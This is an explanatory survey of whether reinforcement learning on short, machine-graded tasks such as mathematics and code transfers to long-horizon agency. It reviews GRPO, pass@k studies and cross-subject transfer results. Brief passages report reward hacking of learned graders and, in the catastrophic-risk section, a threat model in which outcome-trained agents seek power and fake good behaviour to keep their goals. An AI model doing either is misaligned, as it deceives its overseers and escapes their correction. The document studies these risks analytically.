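# Whether reinforcement learning on short verifiable tasks transfers to open-ended long-horizon agency

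## The question and the training methods behind it

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Since late 2024, AI companies have applied it on a large scale to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They started with problems that a program can grade. A typical example is a school mathematics competition problem, which has one numerical answer that a program can compare with the key in at most a few seconds.

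Running a business for a year is a different sort of work from solving competition problems. The owner signs a lease in January, hires a manager in March and drops a product line in June. The December accounts reflect all of these decisions, along with the weather and whatever competitors did, so nobody can say with much confidence which decision earned the money. Researchers disagree about whether training on competition problems and other short, quickly graded tasks also makes a model better at running the business, or whether a model has to learn that from the long-run results of businesses or something like them. The question matters partly because a training run can grade millions of attempts at competition problems, while a year of business takes a year unless someone builds a simulation of it.

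### Learning from problems that a program can check

A language model starts with pretraining, which adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to imitate what people wrote rather than to get problems right.

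Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes later. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name for training in which the model earns a reward only when a program confirms that its response is correct. In each round, the training software picks a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it samples each token from a range of likely ones. A program then extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the key; for a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against test cases. An algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the successful attempts a little more probable and the failures a little less. One complete attempt, from prompt to reward, is called an episode, or rollout. A reward given once, at the end, for the final result is called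 an outcome reward.

*Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts, made up of mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a word limit. A correct response earned a reward of 10 and an incorrect one earned 0. In a model with 8 billion weights, accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The run was fairly small and the model had already had a good deal of other training, so the result is weak evidence about what a bigger run could do.

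RLVR leaves open how strongly each attempt should change the model. *Tulu 3* relied on an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the second network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

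Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std

where mean and std are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes an attempt more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable.

If two of eight attempts at a problem pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

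In GRPO, if all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time. When only one of the eight attempts passes, it gets a large advantage of +2.65. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

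The whole attempt also receives a single reward, so training reinforces a wrong turn in a successful attempt as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Only repetition over many attempts separates the two. That much repetition seems practical when a computer finishes each attempt in minutes, but much less practical when each one runs for days.

The full objective also limits how much credit a single update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

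### From single answers to agents

The current period began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad, rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI disclosed little about the training method.

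DeepSeek published one four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It trained a pretrained model with GRPO, without giving it any further worked solutions to copy. In each update, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response kept to a required format. After 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's pass@1 on the AIME (the share of problems it solves in one attempt) had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses had also grown much longer, and it had begun to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although the reward covered neither habit. Researchers dispute whether the training created those habits or brought out something already present from pretraining.

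In 2025, researchers applied the same training methods to agents, which are language models that act in a loop: the model calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it stops. The software that supplies the tools, the prompts and the loop is called the harness. In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained agents directly in the digital environments where they would work. Earlier methods had completed fewer than half of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark that uses such an environment. At about the same time, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI trained the agent with the methods behind o1, and in *Introducing deep research* it attributed the agent's planning to end-to-end reinforcement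 learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks.

Zhang and colleagues formally distinguish the two kinds of training. In the first, a model sees a prompt and produces one response a, which ends the episode. Training maximises the expected reward, E[r(a)]. In the second, an agent passes through a series of situations s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sees only part of each, and takes an action aₜ each time. Training then maximises the expected total E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. The reward R may still be a single outcome reward at the end, or it may be a dense reward, which distinguishes partial success or arrives during the episode.

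In an agent's task, the environment reacts at every step, so an early mistake, such as deleting a file, changes every situation that follows. A short verifiable task can also require a lot of text, but nothing outside the model reacts until it has answered. DeepSeek, for example, let its model write more than 30,000 tokens on a single question. *Agentic RL*, Wolfe's overview of training methods, also traces the practical difference to the environment. The weight updates are much alike in both settings, and the hard part is producing the episodes, each of which needs its own isolated copy of the environment. Long episodes do cause some problems for GRPO. According to Wolfe, the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO because attempts at the same long task broke into different numbers of pieces, of very uneven length, which made GRPO's group comparison awkward.

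Building practice environments has become an industry. Barber and Denain, in a post for the research group Epoch AI, call these environments central to how the leading labs train their models. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

### Three gaps between the practice and the work

Transfer means that training causes improvement on tasks unlike those in the training. For practice on competition problems to help a model run a business, the skills it learns must still work when the subject, task length, and quality of feedback change.

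The most familiar of these is subject matter. Mathematics and programming are a small part of what people do, and a model that has learned when to try a proof by contradiction may or may not have learned anything about reading a lease.

A long-horizon task is one in which many dependent steps lie between an early decision and the result that shows whether it was good. Total working time alone does not make a task long-horizon, because the steps must depend on one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row. METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since a thousand people could divide up the problems and finish in about an hour. Its typical long task is repairing a complicated system in which every repair exposes another fault that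 makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

METR also supplies the standard measure of task length, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR pays experts to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

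The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A long horizon on them is therefore evidence about the gap in length, but much weaker evidence about the other gaps. By May 2026, METR was also warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

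The quality of feedback depends on how soon a grade arrives and how far it can be trusted. An answer key does well on both counts. OpenAI trained deep research on tasks that ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended ones with a rubric, a list of things a good response should contain, and used a language model to grade the responses. Models can find ways to score well with such graders without doing the task well, a failure known as reward hacking that answer keys mostly avoid. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its team had seen this happen, so they refused to use learned graders for mathematics and code. They later used them for helpfulness and other general qualities, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use risked reward hacking. Feedback is worse still for work like running a business, where the grade is late and noisy and comes only once.

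A task can be hard in one respect and easy in another. Rewriting a large program so that it behaves exactly like the original may take months, yet a machine can check the result. A joke takes a few seconds to write but has no answer key. The business is hard in every respect. It is also an open-ended task, meaning that it has no fixed answer or complete specification, and choosing what to aim at is part of the work. It requires strategic competence, which is skill at choosing and revising plans whose worth shows only much later. A model that writes software for a day without help has improved greatly at long tasks, but it may have improved little at tasks with poor feedback.

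### Two answers

One answer is that long-run competence is built from short skills. On this view, a model that has learned to break problems down, notice its own mistakes and try something else across many kinds of quickly graded task already has most of what a long project requires. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a position close to this view. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, he argued from the history of pretraining. The first GPT model trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised badly, and generalisation appeared only with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is partway through a similar broadening, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. He thinks developers build many environments to give models breadth rather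 than to cover every skill, much as they pretrain models on a broad sample of text rather than on every possible sentence.

Patel asked why, if models generalise this well, companies pay for environments that teach them to use Slack, and why it should matter so much whether a task is verifiable. Amodei partly conceded the point, putting the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90% and expressing a little fundamental doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. But Amodei was "almost sure" even about those, because models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them.

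Amodei sees unpublished results, but he has a large stake in them and gives no figures in the interview. His comments also concern the subject of the training tasks and the kind of feedback more than the length of the tasks. His analogy is compatible with a training mix that includes long tasks, so the claim that short ones suffice goes further than he did. The usual argument for that stronger claim is that a long task consists of many short ones, so a model that makes mistakes less often on each will get further before it fails.

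If this answer is right, training on short checkable tasks should also improve a model's performance on long tasks it never trained on. The improvement may be smaller on the long tasks, but the gap should shrink as the training tasks become more varied. For example, a model should run a simulated business for a year better than its predecessor did, even if it never trained on such a simulation.

The rival answer is that long-run competence needs training on long-run outcomes. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They observe that language models have mostly worked in short episodes, where a user asks, the model answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next exchange. The model aims only at results within the current episode. People act in a stream of experience that lasts for years, and many of their sensible actions bring no immediate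 benefit, or make things worse for a while, and pay off only in combination with others. For example, a shop that trains its staff loses money on the training this quarter. If the reward is given before the benefit arrives, reinforcement learning will discourage the training, even with more practice on short episodes.

Silver and Sutton also object to having experts rate plans before anyone has tried them, because a model trained on those ratings cannot learn strategies that experts underrate. They want rewards to come from consequences instead, such as exam results for a language tutor, or resting heart rate and sleep for a health adviser.

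On this view, a model trained only on short tasks should stop improving on tasks where the right move looks bad at first, even while its scores on short tasks keep rising, and training on long-run results should make it improve again. The essay offers no experiment that tests this on language models, and some of the history it recounts weakens its case. Reinforcement learning produced agents that mastered Go, StarCraft and Dota, games in which a move can pay off much later. But Silver and Sutton themselves say that those agents never progressed from closed simulations to open-ended problems, and breadth came instead from training on human text. Silver has since gone further than the essay's argument requires. His new company trains its systems with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

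Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, share Amodei's belief that training on a broad range of tasks will produce generalisation, but they think the training of 2025 was much too small and narrow to achieve this and left models unreliable outside the contexts they had trained in. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems, or roughly six years of human work at five minutes per problem. They also estimate that using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as the leading labs use for pretraining would require about 10,000 years of work, spread over thousands of environments. To supply these tasks, they propose "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification of existing software and has to reproduce its behaviour exactly. Such a task can represent a month of human work, and a program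 can still grade it.

Even so, they doubted that this would produce competence at high-level management or at planning outside software. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI labs, so it gains if labs conclude that they need many more. The doubt about management goes against that interest, so it probably deserves more weight than the forecast.

People who build agents have tended to act on both answers. Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford* recounts that the deep research team had already seen training on mathematics, science and code carry over to other domains. The team then tried training directly on tasks that users do every day, with an agent that works for 5 to 30 minutes at a time. The lesson in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* was to optimise an agent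 end to end for the task it will perform.

If a company trains a model on short and long tasks together and the model improves at both, the result doesn't show whether training on short tasks alone would have been enough. A clearer test would compare two models with equal skill at short tasks, only one of which was trained on long-run results. If both ran the simulated business equally well, short-task skills would have been enough to run it.

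### The link to catastrophic risk

The dispute matters for catastrophic risk because slow feedback may limit what AI can learn, and because training on outcomes may shape what an AI aims at as well as what it can do. Silver and Sutton suggest that unavoidable delays, such as the time needed for drug trials, may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. That brake is weaker if models can learn long-run competence from short tasks. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes how training on long-run outcomes could lead to catastrophe. Training models for jobs like running a company is lucrative, and rewarding long-run results favours models that seek resources and power, which help with almost any long-run goal. Enough of this training would produce an agent with coherent long-term goals. Most such agents would have reason to fake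 good behaviour to keep those goals, and from then on the rewards would no longer correct them. The researcher put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20 to 25% in early 2024 and still considered it the most worrying route in November 2025, while noting that there had not yet been much of the training that would lead to it. Silver and Sutton are more hopeful. They expect people to notice a bad reward and adjust it, though they grant that agents which act alone for long periods leave fewer chances to step in. Steven Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts their forecast that powerful AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but rejects the idea that anyone already knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

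## Whether training on mathematics and code adds skills or selects existing ones

If RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, then pretraining limits how much practice at mathematics can help the model run a business. That limit is looser if RLVR can also build skills that pretraining left out. Most of the evidence comes from giving models many attempts at the same problem.

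### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When k is large, pass@k is close to the share of problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

Researchers compare a trained model with its base model, the same model before RLVR. If training added skills, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even with hundreds of attempts, and it should stay ahead as both models get more attempts. If the base model catches up and overtakes it, the base model could probably already produce the solutions, and training only changed how often each one came up.

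Suppose a test has two problems, A and B:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model is much more accurate, but it has only a 23% chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts, while the base model almost always does. The trained model leads up to 13 attempts, after which the base model leads.

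Training can make the model worse at B because it so rarely solves B. With eight attempts per problem, the base model fails all eight at B about 85% of the time, and B then contributes nothing to the GRPO update. At least one of the eight attempts at A succeeds more often than not. If the two problems need different approaches, updates that favour A's approach can make the model less likely to use the one B needs.

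### The case for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They compared each model with a version trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. On six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to the AIME, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the six, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Results were similar on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures.

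The team also ran its own training, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 olympiad-style problems. Over 450 training steps, pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 similar problems held out of training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

Guessing is a poor explanation for the base model's correct answers, even though hundreds of attempts give it hundreds of chances to guess. For the hardest grade-school math problems that each model had solved, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the correct answer. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

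The results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 stayed within about two points of the base model's and was sometimes slightly higher. The experiments are better evidence that RLVR added few solutions than that it necessarily removes existing ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, later tested how much of the gain from training depends on a small share of the tokens in a solution. They used a 4-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. The base model wrote the solutions, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright",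 as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

So the base model could already do nearly all of the writing and calculating, and it mostly lacked a few good choices of direction. It may still have had to learn those choices. When the researchers simply made the base model's likely solutions even likelier, they got no consistent gain on the AIME. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) likewise found in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that this helped only a little, and that rewarding correct answers helped more. Even if RLVR only selects, then, the grader supplies information about which solutions are worth selecting.

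### Longer training and harder problems

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR does expand what a model can solve if training lasts long enough. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for longer and on more varied tasks than was usual. It also periodically replaced the reference copy that limits how far a model drifts, so the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model could stay ahead of the base model even when both had many attempts at each problem (large k). They thought base models caught up mainly in subjects where those models were already well trained.

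Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which put ProRL's models through a harder test, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved. Of these, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' view of where new skill appears. But the ProRL model also failed 175 questions that the base model had solved. On one hard graph-colouring puzzle, where linked points must get different colours, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL's first model kept its lead over the base model through the largest number of attempts shown.

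A model may have learned something new even if it loses the ability to solve more problems than it gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that once a model solves a problem one time in eight, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it can make the model less likely to try approaches that other problems need. They trained a 7-billion-weight model for 20 rounds through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth round and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

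In another run, the team trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Unlike standard GRPO, this version penalised the failed attempts, which pushed the model to try different ones. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This gain may not reflect new skills, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

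Another way to look for new skill is to measure how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that it was quite likely to write them for two AIME problems. In 2026, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which tests a different training objective, reported that the base model was unlikely to write the solutions to three AIME problems that only the paper's newly trained model could solve. Both samples are tiny, and the training methods differ.

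A cleaner experiment controls what the model saw in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a very small model (100 million weights) on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained it with GRPO on problems of various lengths. For problems of 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The grader checked every step as well as the answer, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement.

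Pretraining still mattered a great deal. When the researchers moved the same arithmetic to an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked well at 1%. Qu (2026) found a related limit in *Primitives and Paths*. Small models that had mastered every component of a task could still fail to learn the whole task if no complete solution turned up during training.

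There is less evidence about agents. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 when given 64 attempts at each, compared with 77 for the base model. It solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. *KARL* (2026), a report on a larger search agent, finds that reinforcement learning let the agent do better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. That is a big improvement, but sixteen attempts is too few to rule out the base model overtaking the trained agent with more attempts, as base models have in mathematics.

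The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly selects existing skills in subjects that pretraining covered well. It can also extend what a model can do, mainly on problems the model already solves occasionally, and those successes may help it solve slightly harder problems in the next round. It is hard to judge how much a large model would gain from many such rounds, because most of these experiments used small models and fairly short training.

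### Why selection matters for agents

Even if training only selects existing skills, it could greatly improve an agent's performance on long tasks. Suppose a task needs fifty good steps in a row and the model takes a good step 1% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.01⁵⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which is too small for it to succeed in any feasible number of attempts. If training raises the chance of a good step to 99%, the chance of finishing rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

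The base model could already take every step of the task, so a pass@k test on single steps would show no new skill. But training would raise pass@256 on the whole task from almost 0% to almost 100%. It would therefore be correct to say that training selected existing skills, judging by the single steps, and also that it added a new capability, judging by the whole task.

The example also suggests why it could help to start with short tasks. An agent trained only on the whole task, with a single outcome reward, would never succeed and so would never learn. Training on short tasks first could make the individual steps reliable, provided that the short tasks reward the same kinds of step.

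Pass@1 is also closer to what most agents need. Someone with an answer key can make 256 attempts at a mathematics problem and keep the one that works, but a business owner can't sign 256 leases and keep the best. Losing variety is still a disadvantage, because an agent whose usual approach fails needs to think of another.

The harder problem for transfer is that reinforcement learning selects only what it rewards. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about hiring, so a pretrained model can probably suggest a sensible candidate some of the time. Training on competition mathematics rewards good algebraic steps, and it makes good hiring decisions more common only if the two depend on some of the same habits.

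### Habits that might carry over

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four reasoning habits: checking results, backtracking from dead ends, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, a small Qwen model that already showed these habits improved far more under reinforcement learning than a Llama model of the same size that lacked them. This result is consistent with training mainly strengthening habits that a model already has.

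In the AIME experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the trained model used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its responses were twice as long. Inserting such words by fixed rules didn't produce the same benefit, so the gain seems to depend on when the model stops to reconsider and what it does next.

An agent needs to check its work, but it often has to do so by running something or looking something up, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem can reread its own argument. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent on programming tasks from Surge AI, the data company where they work. After training, the agent was better at covering every requirement and leaving working features intact. It based its tests on the specification instead of its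 own code, and it built its own checks when none were available. They call this "a way of finishing work". The agent also took fewer steps, with the median on one benchmark falling from 150 to 98, so an agent doesn't necessarily need to work longer to do these things. However, the researchers read examples only from tasks that the agent had newly solved, where improvements are easiest to find. The agent also learned these habits from agent tasks, so the result doesn't show that training on mathematics would have taught them.

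Backtracking may carry over less well. In a chain of reasoning, a model can abandon a bad idea and lose only the words it has written. An agent that has sent an email or paid a supplier can't take the action back, so it needs to notice beforehand which steps are irreversible, and solving mathematics problems gives it no practice at that. Any long project requires setting subgoals, but a competition problem always states the final goal. A business owner also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing, and training against answer keys doesn't reward a model for making that choice well.

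## How far gains in mathematics and code reach other kinds of task

If a model trained only on mathematics learns general habits such as checking and backtracking, it should also improve at other subjects. Researchers test this by scoring a model on many subjects before and after training. They often compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by a person or another model. Both methods can use the same problems, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of the subject.

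### New rules for the same task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made an early claim that reinforcement learning teaches general rules while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to memorise. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model chose its moves by compass direction during training, but had to use left and right in the test.

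Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate at the card game under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, and its move accuracy in the navigation task from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the card game success rate to 3.4%. It also lowered move accuracy in the navigation task to 1.3%, probably because the model kept answering with compass directions.

Changing the value of a king is a much smaller change than moving from algebra to contract law, so this result is weak evidence about transfer between subjects. The reinforcement learning also let the model try each problem several times, reading a program's comment on its answer before each new try. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more tries helped the model handle the new rules.

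### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between subjects in more than 20 open-weight (downloadable) models, using mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as science and programming, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. Training method predicted transfer better than model size or family did. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine of the listed models trained with supervised fine-tuning had got worse on average, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had improved.

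Those models also differed in their training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model that had been through pretraining only, and used 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned through SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, which included long chains of reasoning. The scores, in per cent, were:

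| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all of these scores, though the last two only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did about as well on science and planning but made the model worse at other tasks. When Huan and colleagues asked the SFT model for a short resignation email, it produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive deliberation about the instructions.

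The planning score matters most for agents and rose by far the most, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would act. ACPBench consists of multiple-choice questions about actions and plans, so the model never carries out a plan or sees one fail. The starting score of 10.7% is suspiciously low, since random guessing normally does better on a multiple-choice test. The untrained model probably failed to give answers the grading program could read. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 64.3% with its long reasoning switched off, about the same as the model trained on mathematics. Much of the 55-point gain may therefore have come from learning how to answer a question, which SFT taught equally well.

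The low starting score also inflates the paper's overall measure of transfer, the Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

A rise from 10.7 to 65.4 is a relative gain of 511%, while the relative gain in science is only 35%. The reported index for other reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning is 79.6, but without the planning test it would be about 15, which is still positive transfer but much less.

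The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts. On-policy training transferred better with both reinforcement learning and supervised learning. A model's own attempts are already close to what it would normally write, so learning from them changes it less. On one algebra problem, the reinforcement learning model used 15 tokens that ranked differently in the starting model's predictions, compared with 390 for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The smaller changes help to explain why the model kept its other skills, but not why some of them improved.

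SFT may also have looked worse because Huan and colleagues ran it for only one and a half passes through the data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that performance on other subjects can fall early in SFT, then recover and improve as training continues.

### Where the gains stop

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found much less transfer. The observational half of the study compared 18 open-weight models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks. On average, the trained models scored 2.87 points higher in the subjects they had trained on and 3.19 points lower in others.

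Outside the training subjects, the changes behind those averages ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, so some of the failures to transfer may just be due to poor training. Some of the largest gains are also doubtful. One model solved 0.5% of a set of easy programming problems before training and 76.8% after, which looks more like learning to format its answers correctly than learning to program.

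Hu and colleagues got clearer results when they grouped them by subject. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on "knowledge-intensive" tasks, which covered medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

The interventional half of the study used separate copies of one 1.5-billion-weight model, each trained on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive questions. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. It improved slightly at programming, so the losses came from the knowledge-intensive tasks, mostly finance, where its score fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Its score on legal reasoning barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.5%.

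More training on mathematics didn't improve performance on other tasks. In a longer run, the model had gained 1.74 points on mathematics and lost 0.31 on other tasks after 100 steps. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47.

Hu and colleagues think that gains carry over when two subjects require similar patterns of reasoning, and can vanish when they don't. To measure similarity, they had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning, carrying out a step or checking. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in each subject, using the Jeffreys divergence:

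J(P, Q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of steps of type i in the two subjects. It is zero when the shares are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks.

This fits the easy transfer between mathematics and code, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the divergence is the same in both directions and the transfer wasn't. Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved performance in mathematics, but not the reverse. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes structured reasoning as a part. The labels also record only the type of step a model takes, so checking a sum and checking whether a contract clause is enforceable both count as checking, although they require different knowledge.

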